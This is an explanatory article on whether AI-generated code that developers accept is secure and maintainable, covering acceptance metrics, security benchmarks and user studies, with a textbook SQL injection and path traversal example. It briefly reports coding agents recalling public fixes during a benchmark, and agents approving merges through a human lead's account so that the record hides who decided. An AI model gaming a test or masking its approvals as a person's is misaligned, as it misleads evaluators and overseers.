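# Quality, security and churn of accepted AI-generated code

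## What it means to accept AI-generated code

AI coding assistants use a large language model, a neural network trained on text and source code, to write software for a developer. Some are completion tools, which suggest the next few words or lines as the developer types. GitHub Copilot began this way; its maker, GitHub, hosts the code for a large part of the world's software projects. Other assistants are agents, which take an instruction in plain language and then read files, run commands and edit code by themselves, sometimes for many minutes.

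A developer accepts AI-generated code by pressing a key to take a suggestion, keeping an agent's edit, or merging a finished set of changes into a project. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. Vendors treat a high rate as a sign of success. For example, GitHub's customer guide *About Copilot usage metrics* says a high rate means that suggestions are "relevant and useful". Since April 2026, GitHub has also trained its models on the output that individual users accept or modify, unless they opt out.

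Whether accepted code is good code is a separate question, and "good" has more than one meaning here.

### Three meanings of good code

Suppose the developer of a web shop asks an assistant for a Python function that looks up an order by its number. Order numbers in this shop contain only letters and digits. The assistant proposes this:

```python
def find_order(number):
    db = sqlite3.connect("/srv/shop/orders.db")
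    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function does what the developer asked. It returns the right order for every genuine order number, and a test that creates an order and then looks it up will pass.

The function is vulnerable to attack because its third line inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` in place of an order number makes the condition true for every row, so the function returns every customer's orders. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, lists this one as CWE-89, SQL injection.

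The code is also hard to change later because the database's location is written inside the function. If the assistant writes the same line into twenty other functions, moving the database means finding and editing twenty-one copies. Programmers call this a code smell, meaning a pattern that makes code harder to maintain without necessarily making it fail. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites an analysis by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which maintenance accounts for around 70% of the total cost of software.

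An ordinary test checks only the first of these properties. To check the other two, someone has to review the code or run static analysis, which automatically searches source code for patterns that match known defects without running it. A static analyser can flag a database command built by joining strings, but it cannot determine how often the shop will move its database.

### From suggestion to merged code

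The order function can count as accepted at several points on its way into the shop's software, including the commit and the pull request. A commit is a saved set of changes in a project's version history. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project, which others can review first.

| Stage | Who decides | What they can see | What stays on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Rules in the editor plugin | The code around the cursor | A count of suggestions shown |
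| Accepted in the editor | The developer | The suggestion and the open file | Accepted or not, length, time |
| Edited | The developer or the agent | Error messages, results of running the code | How far the text has moved from the suggestion |
| Committed | The developer or the agent | All changed lines together | Account, time, message, changed lines |
| Reviewed | Colleagues, review software | Changed lines, description, test results | Comments and approvals |
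| Merged | Anyone with merge rights, or an agent using their account | The above, plus the approvals | Account, revision, check results, time |
| Present weeks later | Usually nobody | Whatever later work brings into view | The version history |

Most opportunities for a completion pass without the developer seeing a suggestion. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) counted completion events for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks. The average user's editor registered 13,085 moments when a completion might have been appropriate. Copilot showed a suggestion at 1,872 of them, and the user accepted 504.

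*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding tool used at a large technology company. The tool shows each suggestion as grey text at the cursor, and the developer accepts it with a single keystroke. The company's log records the preceding code, the suggestion, the editor version, the timing, the share of the suggestion that the developer took and whether they accepted it, but not why. A developer who presses Tab on the order function because it looks like what they were about to type therefore leaves the same record as one who checked every line.

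What counts as acceptance also depends on how the vendor measures it. GitHub counts an acceptance when a user clicks "apply to file", "insert at cursor" or the built-in Copy button, but not when they copy with Ctrl+C. The count therefore includes code that someone copied with the button only to read elsewhere, and misses code that someone copied by keyboard and pasted into the product. GitHub includes agent edits in lines added but not in lines suggested, because an agent writes straight into the file, so the ratio of the two is meaningless for agents. The developer decides afterwards whether to keep the edit, undo it or ask for another attempt.

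Developers often edit completions after accepting them. Among Ziegler and colleagues' users, on average 64% of accepted completions remained unchanged after 30 seconds, and 46% after ten minutes. Including completions with edits to less than a third of the text raises these figures to 86% and 76%. So developers often accept a completion first and finish deciding what to keep later, when they can see error messages and test results.

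For agents, the commit is a better measure of acceptance. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived into a commit. Developers deleted most of the remainder, and the agents rewrote much of what was left. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, known as vibe coding, the surviving share rose to 65.0%. Baumann and colleagues do not conclude that this code was better, because the agent may have produced what the user wanted more often, or the user may have checked it less closely. The same uncertainty applies to acceptance at every later stage.

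Researchers rely on markers that some agents add to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a commit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, annotates its commits by default, which let *Agentic Much?* (2026) identify 90,321 of them. If a tool adds no marker, or a user removes it, the commit looks the same as one written by a person.

A second person is supposed to check code during review, but *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. AI tools alone reviewed 59% of the rest, and people alone reviewed 10%. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, the agents' went without a review slightly less often than the humans' (29% against 35%). The two differed more in who reviewed them, as people alone handled 8% of the reviewed agent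 pull requests and 25% of the reviewed human ones.

A maintainer can read the changes and merge them without writing anything, so an empty review record does not prove that nobody looked. A recorded comment may not reflect a careful review either, because Duma and colleagues count comments as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. When people do engage, AI-generated code seems to take more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code across 278,790 review conversations.

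Merging is the most official form of acceptance, but it is an incomplete measure of an agent's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, in which 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. Merged code may therefore include a person's repairs. Projects can also reject pull requests because of their workflow rather than a fault in the code.

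The record of an approval may not even show who decided to accept the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup where agents worked through the technical lead's GitHub account. GitHub recorded the approving account, the revision, the check result and the time, but not who had decided or what anyone had read. Over two weeks in October 2026, 71 of 263 merges into the main version had only an approval submitted by an agent, and each of these appeared as an ordinary approval by the lead. Data from one heavily automated startup can't establish a rate for the industry, but the case shows that approvals by an agent and by a person can look identical afterwards.

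After the merge, code stays in place without anyone having to decide to keep it. The order function and its security hole may remain for years because the function works, or because no one has had reason to open the file. Researchers measure this last stage from the version history, either as survival or as churn, which the analytics firm GitClear defines as the share of lines reverted or updated less than two weeks after they were written. The result depends on measurement choices that have little to do with quality. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* lists several, including whether to exclude third-party code copied into the project and what counts as a change. In one earlier study, up to 15.5% of updates to methods (named blocks of code) were non-essential edits such as renames.

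### What acceptance was first shown to track

The case for taking the acceptance rate seriously goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, all at GitHub, who studied which of Copilot's usage measures best matched how productive developers felt. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free technical preview who had agreed to receive messages, and matched 2,047 responses to usage data from the weeks around early 2022. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale, and the team averaged the ratings into one score.

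The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.21 for accepted completions per hour and 0.16 for accepted characters per hour. It was only 0.06 for the share of accepted completions still unchanged after 30 seconds, and 0.00 for the share unchanged after ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues' explanation is that a suggestion can help as a template to tinker with, even if little of it remains.

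The correlation of 0.24 is modest. It accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score and does not establish cause, since people who like a tool may both accept more of its suggestions and rate themselves more highly. More importantly, the study measured perceived productivity rather than code quality, and nobody inspected the code. Only one of the twelve statements concerned quality, and for it respondents gave their opinion on whether code they wrote with Copilot was better than what they would have written without it. The developer who accepted the order function could honestly have agreed with all twelve statements.

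The paper does "not recommend acceptance rate as singular and ultimate criterion of quality". It notes that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions would probably not be especially productive. It also warns against optimising the rate, since a tool that cut each suggestion in half and offered the halves in turn would get two acceptances for the same code. It suggests using the rate for narrower jobs, such as comparing small changes to a model.

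Later evidence ties acceptance even more closely to the developer and the setting. Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions across 66,329 logged interactions. Suggestions were accepted more often when the developer and project had a history of accepting them, after longer gaps between suggestions, with less code before the cursor, and in older versions of the editor. A small neural network built on these features, none of which measures whether the code is correct or safe, predicted the developer's choice before the suggestion appeared. Its accuracy was 92% on a test set balanced between the two outcomes. Quality may still affect acceptance, because developers may accept more often where the tool works well, but this can't be distinguished from habit in the logs.

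### How much code developers accept now

Acceptance rates for completions changed little in the years after Ziegler and colleagues reported 27%. GitHub's *The economic impact of the AI-powered developer lifecycle* (2023) reported nearly 30% across 934,533 users. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) found that developers at ZoomInfo, a business-data company, accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, so the accepted suggestions were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

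With agents, companies have turned to a different measure, the share of code that AI writes. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from more than a quarter in late 2024. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, asked developers at more than 500 organisations what share of their merged code they believed AI had written, and put the figure at about 30% for the first quarter of 2026. In Baumann and colleagues' open-source sessions, agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines, among early adopters who had volunteered their logs. These figures have different denominators, so they can't be compared as a trend. Google's figure also leaves out code that engineers rejected, so it can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate.

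## Why working code can still be insecure

Before accepting a suggestion, a developer can find out whether the code works by running it on an ordinary input and looking at the result. This rarely shows whether the code is secure, because checking security means thinking of inputs that no ordinary user would type, or of effects that don't appear in the result.

### One query, line by line

The security hole in the web shop's order function comes from these two lines:

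```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The upper line builds a command in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. It joins three pieces of text: the start of the command, which ends with an opening quotation mark, then whatever the visitor typed, then a closing quotation mark. The lower line sends the command to the database and returns every row that matches. When a customer types `A1042`, the database receives this:

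```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = 'A1042'
```

When an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, it receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the order number early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every order matches. The function's own closing quotation mark completes the attacker's last `'1'`, so the command is valid and no error appears.

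The repair is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?"
return db.execute(query, (number,)).fetchall()
```

Programmers call this a parameterised query, or a prepared statement. The question mark reserves a place for a value. The database interprets the command before it fills in the value, so nothing the visitor types can change the command. If an attacker types SQL code, the database treats it as an order number and finds no matching order.

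| Visitor types | Original function returns | Repaired function returns |
|---|---|---|
| `A1042`, a real order | That order | That order |
| `A9999`, no such order | Nothing | Nothing |
| `x' OR '1'='1` | Every order | Nothing |

A developer testing the function would normally enter a real order number and perhaps a wrong one, and the two versions behave identically for both. A search by surname might have exposed the mistake by accident, because the apostrophe in O'Brien would break the command and cause an error. Genuine order numbers contain no apostrophes, so they can't trigger this error.

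Some flaws don't change the output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in code that an AI agent wrote for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent's task was to write the function that checks a typed password against the stored one. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the secure version runs a dummy check so that a refusal takes about as long as any other. The agent's version correctly refused these logins but did so immediately, so an attacker who times the refusals can work out which usernames exist.

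Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, describes a case in the compiler for the programming language Vyper where safety once depended on the order of two lines. Swapping them lets a program write outside the memory reserved for an array, but every functional test in the project still passes. Haynes explains that tests describe what code should do, not what an attacker should be unable to do.

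### How often models propose insecure code

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested the security of GitHub Copilot's code early on, in the summer of the tool's first release. The researchers wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could introduce a particular weakness. Most covered entries in a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, 17 were variations on a single SQL task, and 18 concerned hardware design. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program and checked the 1,689 usable results with a static analyser or by hand, looking only for the weakness that the program was meant to test.

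About 40% of the Copilot programs that Pearce and colleagues tested were vulnerable. The share was 44% for the list of dangerous weaknesses, 37% for the SQL variations and 28% for hardware. The researchers chose these situations because they were risky, so the results don't mean that 40% of all Copilot's suggestions were insecure. They also didn't check whether the programs worked, so a developer might have rejected some of the vulnerable ones for other reasons.

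In the SQL variations, the surrounding code strongly affected whether Copilot's suggestions were secure. Copilot was asked to complete a function that removes an email address from a list of subscriptions, and 6 of its 25 versions were open to SQL injection. When the researchers added a safe database function to the same file, none of 18 versions was vulnerable. When they added an unsafe one instead, 17 of 18 were. Copilot produced the most likely continuation of the existing code, which isn't necessarily the best one. With a tool that works this way, accepting one unsafe query makes the next suggestion more likely to be unsafe.

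Current models make this mistake less often. Veracode (2026), which sells tools for finding security flaws, tested 18 models and reported in October 2026 that they avoided SQL injection 84% of the time. They did far worse on two related weaknesses. They avoided cross-site scripting, where a web page lets a visitor's text run as a program in other people's browsers, only 18% of the time, and log injection, where a visitor's text can forge entries in a program's records, 13% of the time. The overall pass rate was 62%, up from 56% in July, and the two best models reached 73%.

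These results are for models working alone, without security instructions, agent software or human review, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026 edition). Veracode also describes the models' functionality as nearly perfect, but the figure it publishes beside the security score is for syntax, which measures whether the code is well formed. Both the unsafe order function and a function that looked up the wrong order would pass that check.

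Other vendors' tests suggest that the flaws are now in places where they are harder to see. Theori, a security company, had AI agents build 28 applications and then attacked them, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026). SQL injection barely appeared, because the models used parameterised queries without being asked. The most common problem, at 21% of findings, was code that lets a visitor exhaust the server, for example by sending unlimited requests. Close to half of the critical findings were exposed secrets, such as keys in the source code. Errors that let a user reach someone else's data made up 11% of findings in small applications and 28% in a large one.

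The repaired order function could have this last fault. It finds an order safely but doesn't check that the order belongs to the person asking. Unless other code in the shop checks this, anyone who guesses a valid order number can read someone else's order. A developer who tests the page with their own order would see nothing wrong.

DryRun Security, also a vendor, found the same kind of gap when it had three agents build two applications through 30 pull requests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that 26 of the 30 contained at least one vulnerability. Every agent left out access checks in both applications. The agents also wrote code to limit how often a visitor can send requests, but never connected it to the application.

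The vendors' rankings of models conflict. Veracode gives Claude Opus 5.5 a pass rate of 73% and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna 66%. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure programming, gives Opus 5.5 a mean risk score of 43.6 and Luna 19.4, where lower is better. A top rank on one list is therefore weak evidence that a model's code is safe.

### Tests that score function and security together

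A developer who has seen code work still needs to know how often working code is insecure. To measure that, researchers have to run both functional and security tests on the same solution.

Zhao and colleagues did this with SusVibes, a set of 186 features from real open-source projects. A human programmer had written each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers deleted the feature from the version before the fix and had an agent write it again from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. They then tested the agent's code with the project's functional tests and with security tests taken from the fix. They kept a task only if the original human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so every task has at least one solution that works but is insecure.

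Two later efforts tested models from 2026 on tasks from SusVibes. Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time* reports that Ilya Kabanov, an independent researcher, tested four models on 200 tasks in a study that the security vendor Checkmarx commissioned. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, keeps a running leaderboard. The original fixes are public, so an agent can look one up or recall it from training. Endor Labs excludes such solutions from the score. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) counts 17 such solutions for Claude Fable 5.1, 38 for Claude Opus 5 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

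In *BaxBench* (2025), a model writes the server side of a web application, and an automated test then attacks the running program. One of the 28 scenarios is a calculator. A functional test sends it `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that the answer is 5, while an attack sends a programming command instead. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three new runs of these scenarios. Two more tests appeared in October 2026. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) covers six frontier models on tasks of three sizes, and *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) includes a trial of Claude Code on 48 tasks, with five attempts at each.

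| Source | Model or agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Express Computer, on Kabanov | Four models from 2026 | 83–95% | 24–36% | About a quarter to a third |
| Haynes, for Endor Labs | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Haynes, for Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
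| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Six frontier models | 73.6–91.3% | 25.1% at best | About a third at most |
| *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | Three runs without security instructions | 82–93% | 57–64% | 65–75% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 94.2% | 86.7% | 92% |

The share of working code that is secure ranges from about a fifth to more than nine tenths across these tests, so no single figure describes AI-generated code. The share depends heavily on which tasks the researchers picked. SusVibes consists entirely of features that a human programmer got wrong the first time, so it is a hard test and can't show whether agents do worse than people. None of these tests can measure the rate of vulnerabilities in real repositories, where much of the code has little to do with security.

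Even in the most favourable result, functional testing didn't prevent insecure code. The prompt told Claude Code to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified, but for six of the 48 tasks, all five attempts were insecure.

Functional scores are also a poor guide to which tool writes more secure code. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the code editor Cursor produced working solutions to 84.9% of tasks with either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. But 24.0% of solutions both worked and were secure with GPT-5.5, compared with 11.2% with Opus 4.6.

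Security has improved, though. In Endor Labs' results for Claude Code, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 10.6% with Opus 4.6 in March 2026 to 37.4% with Fable 5.1 in September, while the share that worked rose only from 78.2% to 87.2%. Kabanov's study, published in July, found that function had improved but security had not. The newest models have improved on both.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the remaining vulnerabilities. Kabanov found that most models could describe the right defence when asked. In several cases, a model named the defence in its planning notes but still wrote vulnerable code. Reminding models to follow security best practices raised the share of code that was both working and secure by 1 to 8 percentage points. Having the model map out threats before writing code raised that share to 43–49%, and a separate security review afterwards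 brought it to 47–56%.

Asking for secure code can make the code less likely to work. When Zhao and colleagues had an agent identify likely weaknesses first, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. In the trial of Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, a general request for secure code raised the combined score for function and security by about one point but lowered the function score by more than five. More exact instructions can avoid this loss. In one of the new BaxBench runs, a prompt written to match the attacks raised the number of working and secure solutions from 17 to 23 out of 28 without reducing the number that worked. A developer would have to know the attacks in advance to write such a prompt.

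### What acceptance says about security

The tests above measure what models propose. How much of the code that developers accept is insecure also depends on which proposals they choose, and Bayes' rule gives the relation:

P(insecure | accepted) = P(accepted | insecure) × P(insecure) / P(accepted)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the share of accepted suggestions that are insecure. The right side contains the acceptance rate for insecure suggestions, the share of all suggestions that are insecure, and the overall acceptance rate.

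Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 suggestions, of which 400 are insecure. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Acceptance rate, insecure | Acceptance rate, secure | Insecure accepted | Secure accepted | Overall acceptance rate | Insecure share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 120 | 180 | 30% | 40% |
| 35% | 25% | 140 | 150 | 29% | 48% |
| 25% | 35% | 100 | 210 | 31% | 32% |

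Accepted code is more secure than the suggestions overall only if developers accept insecure suggestions at a lower rate than secure ones. If they accept both at the same rate, the accepted code is as insecure as the suggestions were. If they accept insecure suggestions at a higher rate, the accepted code is less secure than if they had picked at random.

The overall acceptance rate stays between 29% and 31% across these cases, while the insecure share of accepted code goes from 32% to 48%. A vendor that records only how many suggestions developers accept can't tell which case it is in.

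If a developer accepts all code that passes its functional tests and rejects the rest, the insecure share of accepted code equals the insecure share of working code, which the benchmarks measure. For Fable 5.1 on Endor Labs' tasks, this share is 57%, or 89 of 156 working solutions. Finding the 89 insecure solutions means reviewing all 156. Haynes estimates that this would cost about $7,800, at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for generating the code.

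Real developers don't follow such a simple rule, and their choices could raise or lower the figure. A developer who recognises the joined-up query as unsafe will reject it and ask for another. But if asking an assistant for secure code makes its code fail more often, developers who judge code by whether it runs will accept that code less often than code written without the request. Jiang and colleagues found that habit and setting largely predict acceptance, which would fit a third possibility, that developers accept secure and insecure code about equally often, but their logs contain no measure of security. A benchmark can't settle this because it doesn't include developers deciding what to accept, so user studies such as Perry and colleagues' give developers an assistant and examine the code they hand in.

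## User studies of security with and without an assistant

The best-known user study found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. Later studies, including two with professional developers in 2026, found little or no difference.

### Five security tasks with a 2022 assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) recruited 54 people for *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* and analysed the work of the 47 who passed a screening question and finished. About two thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% wrote code professionally. Of the 47, 33 were randomly assigned to use an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone had up to two hours, could search the web and knew the problems related to security.

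The assistant used codex-davinci-002, a code-writing model from OpenAI, and appeared in a panel beside the editor. Participants typed a prompt, read the output and copied what they wanted, so accepting code in this study means copying it into the answer.

Three tasks were in Python: encrypting and decrypting text with a given key, signing a message with a given key, and opening a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. The fourth task was to write a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to an SQL database. The fifth was to write a C function that turns the number 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". The researchers dropped a sixth task, showing a user's text in a browser, because its wording was too vague.

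Two of the researchers listed all the mistakes in the answers and ranked them by severity. Two raters then graded each answer separately for correctness and security, and a majority vote of three settled disagreements. For example, an encryption answer counted as insecure if it used a trivial cipher and as partially secure if it had no way to detect tampering.

| Task | Correct, with / without assistant | Secure, with / without assistant | Significant difference reported |
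|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (Python) | 67% / 79% | 21% / 43% | More insecure answers with the assistant (p = 0.017) |
| Signing (Python) | 55% / 64% | 3% / 21% | Fewer secure answers (p = 0.039) |
| File access (Python) | 45% / 36% | 12% / 29% | More answers that mishandled links to other folders (p = 0.019) |
| Database (JavaScript) | 52% / 64% | 36% / 50% | More SQL injection (p = 0.041) |
| Number formatting (C) | 15% / 21% | 21% / 14% | More integer overflows |

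The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

In the database task, the assistant often joined the student's name into the SQL command, which is the same mistake as in the web shop's order function. In the file task, it typically wrote a check like this one:

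```python
def open_safe(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(path)
```

The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes this check because it starts with `/safedir`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the function opens a file outside `/safedir`. A secure version works out the file's real location before checking it. The participants who did this already knew the technique or found it by searching the web. People with an assistant may have searched less.

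The signing task shows how a functional test can lead someone to accept insecure code. Some signing methods need a fresh random number for each signature, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the secret key. The assistant often chose a library documented as insecure. One participant, who had been programming for 44 years, received code with a missing import statement. He added the import, wrote correctness tests, which passed, and submitted the answer.

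On the first four tasks, 18 of the 72 correct answers from participants with the assistant were secure (25%), compared with 18 of the 34 from participants without it (53%). These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Perry and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate the assistant's effect while controlling for student status, programming experience and whether someone had taken a security class. Across all five tasks, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the result was just short of significance (p = 0.056). Among the individual tasks, only encryption had a p-value below 0.05, and its value of 0.018 missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set to reduce the risk of chance findings from running several tests. The other four tasks showed no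 clear effect in this analysis, and in the C task even the raw grades were mixed.

The database result is also reported inconsistently. According to the text, 7% of the group without an assistant (one person in 14) wrote code open to SQL injection, but the table of grades gives 21% (three people). The published p-value of 0.041 matches a count of one. With three, the same test gives about 0.32, which would be no evidence of a difference.

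The researchers acknowledge that students may not represent the developers who use assistants most, and that participants had limited time and nothing at stake in their jobs. Some worked in unfamiliar languages, and one who described herself as very weak in JavaScript said she trusted the machine to know more than she did. The researchers attribute the sample size to the hours needed to observe and analyse each session, but agree that detecting subtler effects would require more people.

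They also traced each mistake through the screen recordings. Among participants with the assistant, 30% made an SQL injection mistake that involved its output, and 6% made one that didn't. This links the mistakes to code that participants accepted, but it can't show how many participants would have made the same mistake without the assistant.

### Confidence, trust and reworked prompts

After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. On all five tasks, the average rating was higher among participants with the assistant than among those without it. Among participants whose encryption answers were insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. The paper gives no significance test for these differences.

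Among people with the assistant, those who wrote secure answers trusted it less than those who wrote insecure ones. On the file task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. On the signing task, the ratings were 1.0 and 3.53, but only one person with the assistant solved that task securely.

People who trusted the output less may have changed more of it before submitting. Perry and colleagues compared each final answer with the closest output from the assistant and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Insecure answers ranged from close copies to heavily rewritten code. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for people with it. On the signing task, the two groups copied at about the same rate.

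Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task, and how they reworked their prompts was related to the security of the result. Prompts that led to secure answers often contained a function declaration or small helper functions. They reused the assistant's previous output much less often than prompts for accepted outputs in general. One participant repeatedly fed the assistant's code back to it and kept the signing library it had first suggested. Only 1% of all prompts mentioned security.

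Participants could also change the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. On the database task, the figures were 20% and 47%.

Distrust and reworking may not have caused the better code, because nobody assigned participants to distrust the assistant or change its settings. People who already knew what secure code looks like would have more reason to doubt a bad answer and ask again. Perry and colleagues make a similar point about temperature, noting that people comfortable with programming tools may both adjust more settings and write safer code.

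### A shopping list in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 people, nearly all students, write parts of a shopping-list program in C, half of them with an assistant. The program stores its items as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. C programmers must manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so cause many of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

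Participants had two weeks to write 11 functions on their own computers. The assistant used a smaller OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, and suggested code inline, much like GitHub Copilot. Both groups received basic functional tests to run on their code.

Three researchers read every function together, without knowing which group had written it, and marked each security weakness. This took 66 person-hours. They classed a weakness as severe if its type was on the list of the 25 most dangerous, then divided the number of severe weaknesses by the lines of code.

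The researchers tested whether they could rule out a rate of severe weaknesses more than 10% higher with the assistant. They did not rely on an ordinary significance test because a small study can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result would be poor evidence that the assistant did no harm. They could rule out such an increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result fell just short of significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

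The 10% is therefore a limit the researchers chose, not an increase they measured. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) mistakenly describes the result of *Lost at C* as 10% more security bugs. The average number of severe weaknesses per line was lower with the assistant, by up to 22%. The researchers borrowed the limit from medical trials because software security has no agreed one, and they published their data so that others could try a different figure.

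Counting weaknesses per function gives a less favourable result for the assistant:

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 |
| Severe weaknesses in them | 290 | 451 |
| Severe weaknesses per function | 2.09 | 2.21 |
| Functions that also passed the basic tests | 84 | 124 |
| Severe weaknesses in them | 180 | 278 |
| Severe weaknesses per function | 2.14 | 2.24 |

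The rate of weaknesses per function was about 5% higher with the assistant. The total number of weaknesses was 56% higher among functions that compiled, mainly because people with the assistant completed more functions. An assistant can therefore increase the number of weaknesses in a project while barely changing the rate per function.

Sandoval and colleagues also found that accepted suggestions, some of them edited, made up 34% of the assisted group's code and contained 36% of its weaknesses. So the suggestions participants kept were about as insecure as the code they wrote themselves.

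For one weakness, the researchers also counted how often participants accepted suggestions containing it. The program stored the address of an item's name instead of making its own copy, so it could later read memory that it had already released. This flaw appeared in the finished code of 24 people with the assistant, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. The published counts add up to 230 suggestions of the flawed code to these people, who accepted 53 of them (23%). The paper gives no rate for suggestions without the flaw, so we can't tell whether participants were more reluctant to accept the insecure ones. The counts also leave out people who avoided the flaw.

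The participants were students, but the researchers cite earlier work that found no difference between students and experienced developers in security-aware coding. They acknowledge that the assignment was deliberately awkward and that other languages or tasks might give other results. About half of the participants who answered a question about their experience had never written a linked list in C before.

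### Why the two results differ

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Five short problems in three languages | Eleven functions of one C program |
| Participants | 47, of whom 33 had the assistant | 58, of whom 29 had the assistant |
| Setting | Two hours, observed | Two weeks, unobserved |
| Assistant | Panel that responds to prompts | Short completions at the cursor |
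| Grading | One security grade per answer | Every weakness, counted per line and per function |
| Statistical question | Do the groups differ? | Is the assisted group more than 10% worse? |

The two studies agree on C, the only language Sandoval and colleagues tested and the only one in which Perry and colleagues found no clear difference. Perry and colleagues found larger gaps in Python and JavaScript tasks that depended on choosing a safe library or a safe way to call it. Participants without an assistant had to look these up, and might have come across a warning or a better example on the way. Sandoval and colleagues' shopping-list assignment fixed the program's structure in advance, so participants had fewer such choices to get wrong.

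The amount of code that people accepted at once may also matter. Someone who copies a whole function from a panel adopts the model's approach to the problem. People using the inline assistant still wrote 60% of the code themselves, and much of what they wrote was insecure too. Both groups averaged more than two severe weaknesses per function, so the code written without the assistant was a low standard for comparison.

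Neither study was large enough to settle the question. Suppose half the people without an assistant wrote a secure answer to a task. By a rough calculation, a study with groups of 33 and 14 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the share with the assistant fell to about 11%. A study that small will miss many real effects and tend to overestimate those it detects. The shopping-list study had more even groups, and each person wrote several functions, but whether its main result is statistically significant depends on whether the code had to pass the basic tests.

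*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes the field's findings as fragmented and notes that they vary with study design. It proposes giving every group identical instructions and checking only working code for security, which neither of these studies fully did.

### Professional developers and newer assistants

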